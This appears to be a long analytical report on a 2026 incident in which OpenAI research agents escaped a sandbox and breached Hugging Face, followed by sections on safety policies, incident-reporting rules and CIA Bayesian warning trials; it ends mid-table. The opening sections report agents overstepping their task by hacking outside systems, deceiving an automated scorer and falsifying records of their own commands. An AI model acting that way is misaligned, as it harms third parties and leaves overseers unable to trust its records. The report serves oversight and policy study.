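OpenAI let two outside organisations examine the agents' records: METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so their findings cover the agents' behaviour far better than the company's earlier decisions.

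Ajeya Cotra of METR afterwards listed five things she had got wrong before she saw the records. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, whereas she had imagined a few agents escaping separately. She had also suspected that press reports of agents leaving notes were garbled, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

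She had also misunderstood the purpose of the attack. OpenAI's July announcement described agents trying to steal the answers to the test. The transcripts showed that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already found a way to generate any flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

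She was also surprised that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own results because the findings would help the others, and that many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were small trials meant to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would rely on the same records.

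Cotra concluded that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating by AI models known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, and other specialists may estimate it very differently. Her list of errors is more useful as evidence. Although she specializes in this kind of risk and had followed the public information, she misjudged the number of agents, their aims and their methods, and on most points the truth was worse than she had assumed. So in July it was reasonable to be unsure whether the incident was less or more serious than it looked.

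### Ability, behaviour and company practice

The agents clearly had considerable hacking ability, since they found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to break into well-defended systems. It is less clear whether this was a jump in capability. OpenAI pointed out in July that the UK AI Security Institute had already found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. The incident could therefore be a continuation of that trend outside the laboratory. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods, though copying a method is easier than discovering it.

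How much the agents achieved together does seem new. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. If so, tests of single agents underestimate what many agents can do together. To find out whether this ability is new, someone would have to test older models on the same tasks, with the same number of agents and the same very large allowance of reasoning.

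The evidence about the agents' behaviour is more disturbing, but it comes from unusual conditions. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and then joined it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. That figure covers only agents that had found the board, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Some of these agents declined to help, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

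The test encouraged persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software controls that ChatGPT uses in public, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Although this is the company's own measurement, it is a good reason not to assume that the public version behaves like the agents in July. It is less reassuring about the next internal test, because developers will again want to remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how much the instructions contributed.

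The case against OpenAI's practices became stronger in August. Klonick had written that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That was a little unfair, since the agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, and even a careful laboratory could have missed one of those. It is much harder to excuse OpenAI for being caught out again three days after an emergency repair, when monitoring software was available but not in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* later drew attention to earlier alerts that Klonick did not know about in July. Those alerts support her main point better than any evidence she had then.

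### Other cases

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That became harder to believe as other companies disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests. OpenAI found a few more cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, though none was as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

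A fault specific to OpenAI would not explain what happened at Anthropic and Meta, so the disclosures make a shared cause more likely, such as testing capable agents on hacking tasks in sandboxes that are too weak. They are poor evidence that such events became more frequent. After July, companies had a new reason to search their old records and publish what they found, which could produce a cluster of disclosures even if the rate of incidents had not changed.

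The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. In some, agents escaped test environments; in others, they faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The total therefore covers more than break-ins, and it is not a failure rate. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. This would help answer questions about ability and behaviour that a company's own announcement leaves open.

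### The responses so far

OpenAI's own measures were the quickest and the most expensive. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold and some other research was slowly resuming. Given what the company knew by then, this was not an overreaction, because the pause could be reversed and continuing risked training more models to behave in the same way. OpenAI says it will restart the largest run when it has more evidence that the models behave as intended, but that condition is too vague for outsiders to tell when the company has met it.

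A new, more precise rule covers the most severe alerts from monitoring software. Responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have to pause the test after an equally severe alert unless they could show that it was safe to continue.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The power would apply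 in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

Klonick objected that the bill addressed the problem as OpenAI had framed it. The timeline supports her. OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27 but chose not to, and when it decided to stop on July 19, it began immediately. A legal duty to have an off switch would not have changed either decision, and no official could have ordered a shutdown, because none knew what was happening. The bill does include a duty to report incidents, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, that duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". An intrusion that began in a structured test might not have counted.

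The bill may still be worth having for other emergencies. Lieu argues that the June order against Anthropic showed Washington improvising with a trade law, with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown. The bill would at least provide for slowing a system down. Its draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so it was not a panicked reaction. It had not become law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress began.

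State officials have examined OpenAI's conduct rather than the power of its models. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the breach, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show what the May team reported and to whom, and how the on-call staff reached their decision in June.

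The European Commission was speaking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, two days before it gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. On December 6, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

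Asking questions first suits an incident with so many possible explanations, and it is far less burdensome than a ban. But five months is a long time if other companies have the same weakness. The Commission may also find that it has no case, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers such escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

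## Rules set before an incident: safety thresholds, reporting duties and escalation

When OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide on June 27 whether to stop a test, they had little guidance on how much evidence was enough. People can settle such questions in advance, while nobody is under pressure, by agreeing on triggers, which are observations that start, strengthen or end a measure. AI companies and legislators had written several such rules before the summer of 2026. The companies' rules mostly concern what a model can do, and the laws mostly concern harm that has already happened, so an ambiguous event in a laboratory can fall outside both.

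### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. A model would cross one of the company's capability thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. These findings did not prove that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic concluded only that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

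Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording shifted the burden of proof to anyone at Anthropic who wanted lighter safeguards. They had to show that those safeguards were enough, without anyone first having to show that the model was dangerous.

Requiring companies to rule out a danger, instead of waiting for proof of it, also shifts the burden of poor tests onto them and gives them a financial reason to improve those tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability. Its tests miss the ability in 40% of the models that have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to 10%. A company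 that only had to act on proof of danger would do nothing more, but one that had to show the chance was below 5% would still have to add safeguards. If the tests missed only 10% of dangerous models, the same pass would bring the chance down to about 3%, and ordinary safeguards would be enough.

The burden was modest because Anthropic kept the measure narrow. It added classifiers that at first screened only for help with biological weapons. They required moderate extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests, though vetted customers could get exemptions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that did not come near the threshold, kept the ordinary safeguards. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to prepare the stricter level before it knew whether the next model would need it. That preparation was probably what most made caution practical, since a company that starts building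 safeguards when the worrying results arrive must either delay the release or release the model without them.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and switched on the matching safeguards. It said in its July 2025 system card (a safety report) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

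Given what the companies knew, neither decision was an overreaction. The possible harm was mass death, and Anthropic, at least, could relax its safeguards if further tests were reassuring. But both companies were judging their own products, and both could choose caution and still go ahead with the release. The two decisions are therefore little evidence of what either company would do if caution meant not releasing a model.

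### How Anthropic's policy reads now

A company can also rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had released Opus 4 without publishing a definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this. That may be right, but a standard only weakly constrains a company that can narrow it just before it applies.

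Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, instead recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe. Developers still bear the burden of proof, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that careless companies will set the pace if only the careful ones pause.

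Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. It promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones. It also promises to delay models that could automate AI research if it is clearly ahead of its rivals and cannot make the strong argument, or if those rivals all have better safety measures. In other cases it may pause but does not have to.

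Another difficulty, besides competition, was ruling out danger. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Any rule that requires developers to rule out danger will have this problem. As models improve, developers can rule out fewer dangers, and eventually the rule requires the strictest safeguards on every new model. A company must then adopt those safeguards, find better evidence or loosen the rule.

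### What the law requires after an incident

Legislators have mostly set their triggers later, at the point where somebody has been harmed.

| Rule | What counts | Who must be told | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
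| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | An AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. They run from the time a company learns that its model was involved. The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to report "without undue delay". California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027.

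Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. One of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

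### An event inside a company's test environment

These rules are hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion because it began in a test and injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report it. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The falsified records described in August strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive, but the agents meant them for an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its controls or monitoring. The exception for tests is less of an obstacle to requiring a report, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking ability, not deception.

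The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy. To decide whether a report is due, someone must work out whether the incident makes mass death or enormous damage materially more likely, which is roughly what officials would want the report to help them find out. Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to the law as a whole, and add that a report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

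The European rules fit the event better. An attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI found the stolen credentials on July 20, so its five days to report would have ended on July 25. However, the AI Act exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a planned trial more than an escape. The exemption should protect OpenAI less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the research model.

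Even a clear duty to report the intrusion would have added little, because OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Reports of the sandbox failures that staff found on June 27 and July 5 would have been more useful. No outsider had been harmed by then, as far as anyone knew, and none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to report them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but normally only every three months, which is too slow for events that develop within days.

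Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events likely to change what officials believe about AI, such as unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields, and security failures. A company could send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency. This approach suits ambiguous incidents because a company could report that a sandbox had failed without first deciding what the failure meant. They also warn against tying the duty to optional risk assessments, because companies would then have a reason to do fewer of them.

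### A proposal for international escalation

A government that receives such a report must decide whether other countries need to know. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for that decision, tests them on ten incidents, and compares them with the rules that existed in April 2026.

A reviewer first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses. The reviewer then escalates some events immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, the reviewer groups incidents that share a root cause and judges the type and severity of the harm. The reviewer also considers whether containing the incident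 requires several countries, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share. The reviewer then escalates the incident, sends an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no action. By these criteria, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a loss of control, and the June 27 discovery might at least have counted as a near miss.

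Gomez and colleagues found four gaps in existing rules:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a single case of smallpox must be reported.
- **Judging each incident alone.** At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any one image might look like a minor incident. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to combine related computer failures.
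- **Thresholds that companies cannot apply.** A developer can hardly tell from its own data when it has breached a law protecting fundamental rights. California's numbers are clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them.
- **Looking for a single event.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm has no start date, and a trigger based on its mere presence would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline.

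The baselines do not exist yet, and building them would require companies to agree on categories and share data. Gomez and colleagues also note that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it.

The framework also has trouble with ambiguous evidence. It screened out an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, apparently because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If the suspicion was correct, the case was of a kind that should be escalated immediately. The ten incidents are also better evidence about missed alarms than about false ones, because nobody applied the criteria to a large number of ordinary reports to see how many would reach foreign governments.

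Gomez and colleagues considered adding novelty as a criterion but left it out because they judged it insufficient by itself. Unlike the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted after the June order, their framework includes no comparison with weaker models. Officials can therefore use it to identify an incident that deserves attention before anyone knows whether it reflects a capability jump, but they need an answer to that question from another source before they choose a lasting response.

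### How much evidence should come first

Rules that apply before any harm occurs need some other justification, and researchers disagree about how strong it must be. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what already exists, and for a plan matching possible policies to different conditions, which would amount to a set of triggers.

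The June order is a good argument for this approach. The comparison with weaker models tested marginal risk, and Anthropic published the results only after the government had forced both models off the market.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A good record also doesn't show that a system is safe. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

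They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register models or report incidents, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They also note that five of the 17 co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, which readers should know but which does not refute the article's argument.

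The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence only for measures that are hard to reverse. They also support incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues criticize them for giving regulators no particular role in it. California has roughly followed the same distinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that consists mostly of process rules. People on either side could consistently have opposed the breadth of the June order and supported a duty to report what OpenAI found on June 27.

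Casper and colleagues, however, underestimate the harm that process rules can do. They describe the downside of compulsory registration as a little unnecessary paperwork, but incident reports can do more damage than that. Amazon's finding led to a worldwide shutdown within two days of reaching the White House. Officials who receive more reports will also need a way to grade them, or they could overreact more often.

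### Slowing down without an incident

In November 2026, Anthropic took precautions that did not depend on interpreting an incident. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites Dario Amodei as saying that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, and reports that the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

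The other measure is a waiting rule, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research aimed at making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the whole industry, by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That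 reason is convincing, although the exact figures depend on a speculative forecast.

The waiting rule may be more useful as time for inspection. The 14-day wait starts when training ends, whatever the tests show, so a dispute over ambiguous evidence cannot delay it. METR and Redwood Research needed only six days with OpenAI's records to correct several basic misunderstandings about the July attack. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. If they can examine each new model during the wait, they might find a dangerous tendency before the model helps to build its successor.

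The training delay is harder to judge from outside, because Anthropic decides when its own progress is satisfactory. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement, but evaluators with access to the company's training schedule could.

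## Bayesian updating: the CIA's warning trials and experiments on belief

Evaluators who examine a new model during a waiting period will often find evidence that points one way but is inconclusive. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried using Bayesian updating to weigh such evidence in warnings of war, which are hard to judge for similar reasons. The signs are ambiguous and a missed attack could be disastrous, but in most months no attack occurs.

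### How pieces of evidence combine

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick's 1967 article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, gives it as R = P × L, where P is the odds on a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives, L is the likelihood ratio of that evidence, and R is the revised odds. When the next piece arrives, R becomes the new P, so the likelihood ratios multiply.

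Zlotnick's example has two boxes of red and blue poker chips. One box is 60% red and the other is 40% red. A gambler draws chips from one of the boxes without knowing which it is, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The odds that it is the mostly red box start out even. Every red chip multiplies those odds by 1.5 and every blue chip divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of red over blue matters. Twelve red chips in 20 draws make the odds about 5 to 1. Fifty-six in 100 make them about 130 to 1, even though the share of red chips is lower.

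Two modest signals can also turn an improbable hypothesis into a very probable one. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on the first test and 20% of those who test positive on the second. If a baby tests positive on both, the probability is 98.3%. The second positive result is evidence for the trait, even though 20% may sound low, because raising the probability from 1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25. The first test has a ratio of 231. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives about 58 to 1.

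Few people see this, and when Piccione and Rubinstein asked 93 students the question, telling them only that the trait was very rare, just 3% gave an answer high enough to be correct. A fifth averaged the two figures and answered 45%, while others multiplied them or took the larger one. The students earned nothing extra for a right answer, but many of the researchers' colleagues, who knew probability theory, were also surprised by it.

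A regulator who receives two separate, mildly worrying reports about a rare danger may therefore have a much stronger reason to act than either report alone would give. How much stronger depends on how rare the danger is. If 20% of newborns had the trait, a positive result on the second test would add nothing, and the answer would be 70%.

### Counting one report twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In the earlier example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability of a capability jump from 5% to 17%. A second independent report of the same strength would raise it to 46%, and a third to 77%. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first company's announcement, the probability should stay at 17%. The right ratio for a later report is how many times more likely that report is if the hypothesis is true than if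 it is false, given the earlier reports. A news story that would have followed the announcement whether or not the hypothesis was true has a ratio of about 1.

In a more extreme case, the CIA received more than 200 reports up to 1962 from agents and refugees who alleged that there were missiles in Cuba. Aerial photographs confirmed none of the reports, and the Soviet Union had not yet sent strategic missiles to any foreign country. Suppose an analyst had judged each report only 1.1 times as likely if such missiles were on their way as if they were not. Multiplying 200 of these ratios together would have turned odds of 10 to 1 against into about 19 million to 1 in favour.

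Zlotnick's remedy was to count events instead of reports. Analysts counted several reports of one event once, and the number of reports affected only a reliability rating, the analyst's estimate of the chance that the information was accurate. If a report might be pure invention, the analyst raised the likelihood ratio to the power of this rating, so a ratio of 1.5 with a reliability of 50% became about 1.2. This shortcut is convenient but does not follow from Bayes' rule.

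Reliability ratings can also make the reasoning circular. An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba will distrust any refugee who claims to have seen them, so no refugee can change the analyst's mind. An official who had already decided that Anthropic was reckless could likewise have dismissed its comparison with weaker models. For the refugee reports, Zlotnick suggested that analysts set aside whether each one was true and ask how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were coming than if they were not.

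### Three trials at the CIA

In the first trial, in 1967, CIA researchers worked through the evidence from the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They started from odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. By mid-September, the calculated odds were 3 to 1 against, which supported the official estimate published that month. By the end of the first week of October, they were even, about a week before an American aircraft photographed the missiles. The people who chose the ratios knew how the crisis had turned out, which weakens this otherwise impressive result.

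A trial in 1969 avoided that problem. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and by August several intelligence officers were warning of a major Soviet attack. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on August 30, six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance of an attack during September. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 85%.

Each week that month, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the fact that the Soviet Union had not called up reservists. The organisers merged these lists and tried to make sure no event appeared twice under different names. Each analyst then judged how likely each event was to have really happened, and how likely it would be if war was coming and if it was not. The organisers used a modified Bayes' rule to turn these answers into a second estimate,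 which became the starting point for the following week.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of war was always lower than the intuitive one; for the sixth, it was always higher. No war came, so any method that gave lower numbers that September would have looked better in hindsight, even one that ignored the evidence. Fisk did not claim to have shown that the method was better at forecasting.

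Fisk valued the trial's record of each analyst's judgments. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of overlooking important facts, and nobody could check. The record showed that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking was irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. A similar record from June 2026 would show whether officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's demonstration meant or about something else, such as Chinese access to the models.

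The CIA later used the method in regular reports to officials. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, traces the project to a suggestion from the agency's director, William Colby. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes three series of these reports from the mid-1970s, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and its neighbours. On the first day of each round, analysts submitted every item they considered relevant, and a coordinator sent everyone the merged list. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had rated the items.

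Most pieces of evidence should change an analyst's probability estimate only slightly. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst sees a 10% chance that Israel is about to attack Syria, and then Israel's finance minister says the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst considers such a remark 99% likely if an attack is coming and 80% likely if not, so the chance rises to 12%.

None of the wars broke out during the reporting periods, and the calculations generally moved towards peace sooner than the analysts' own judgement did. Schweitzer admitted that it was hard to know how well the method predicted anything until a war happened. Zlotnick had already explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) that live trials are uninformative because next week usually looks like this week, so researchers would need a great many trials to catch even a few surprises. Tests of AI warning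 systems will have the same difficulty as long as capability jumps are rare.

### Why the method did not become routine

Schweitzer considered the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis, since the reports were at least three days old when they reached their readers. In June 2026, the US government imposed its order the day after it learned of Amazon's finding. The method also needs many separate pieces of evidence, because with only a few, the result depends mainly on the starting odds.

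A few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the calculated probability they wanted. In the early reports, each analyst's name appeared beside the line showing his probability, and the organisers largely solved the problem by removing the names. An AI company asked to rate evidence about its own product would have a much stronger reason to manipulate its ratings, and removing its name would not help.

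Another problem is that evidence can become less informative as a crisis builds. Zlotnick observed that by the time a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour, an analyst who doubts that it will invade probably expects heavy pressure just short of invasion. Troop movements fit that almost as well as they fit an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the movements are weaker evidence than they look. Someone can similarly explain away one alarming AI test result after another as showing an old ability that nobody had noticed.

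People at the CIA also resisted using numbers. Heuer recalls that analysts were at first sceptical of such methods or even hostile to them, although most later said that the work had been worthwhile. The methods remained a very small part of the CIA's political research because officials mostly asked broad questions that required an essay in reply, such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after its leader Tito died. In KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack remembers "a real injunction" against ever using numbers to explain probability.

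Readers did not always share this dislike. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages on its judgements as an experiment. It asked 750 readers for their opinion, and most of the 128 who replied approved. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, says the practice ended partly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Few other readers asked for percentages, and some analysts feared that the figures looked more precise than they were.

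These reasons mostly concern time, staffing and habit. They do not show that the method gave worse warnings, and the trials could not have established whether it did.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, have since designed a version for fast-moving crises, which would probably need software. Their model includes the credibility of each source, so an analyst need not treat reports from the same source as independent. It also decides in each period whether the analyst should warn or wait for more evidence, by comparing the consequences of a false alarm with those of a late one. They applied it to the days before Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor and found that the fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts had misread. Like the Cuban replay, this test had the benefit of hindsight. The model also assumes that the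 analyst and the decision maker want the same thing, which is often untrue of an AI company and its regulator.

### When people overreact and when they underreact

Without a formula, people can misjudge the combined weight of evidence even when they have rated each piece themselves. Zlotnick cites experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers followed an invented international crisis and gave a likelihood ratio for each new event. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, their overall judgement was typically about 2 to 1.

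Later experiments mostly found underreaction too, but nearly all of them used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) also tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with the reverse. They then asked how likely the card was to have come from each deck. If 60% of the green deck were spades and 60% of the purple deck were diamonds, someone who saw a spade should be 60% sure it came from the green deck.

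Almost everyone updated their beliefs in the right direction, but people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. In the March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that overreaction gave way to underreaction at a signal that is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people on average updated as if that logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table applies this formula to five signals.

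| How often the signal is right | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
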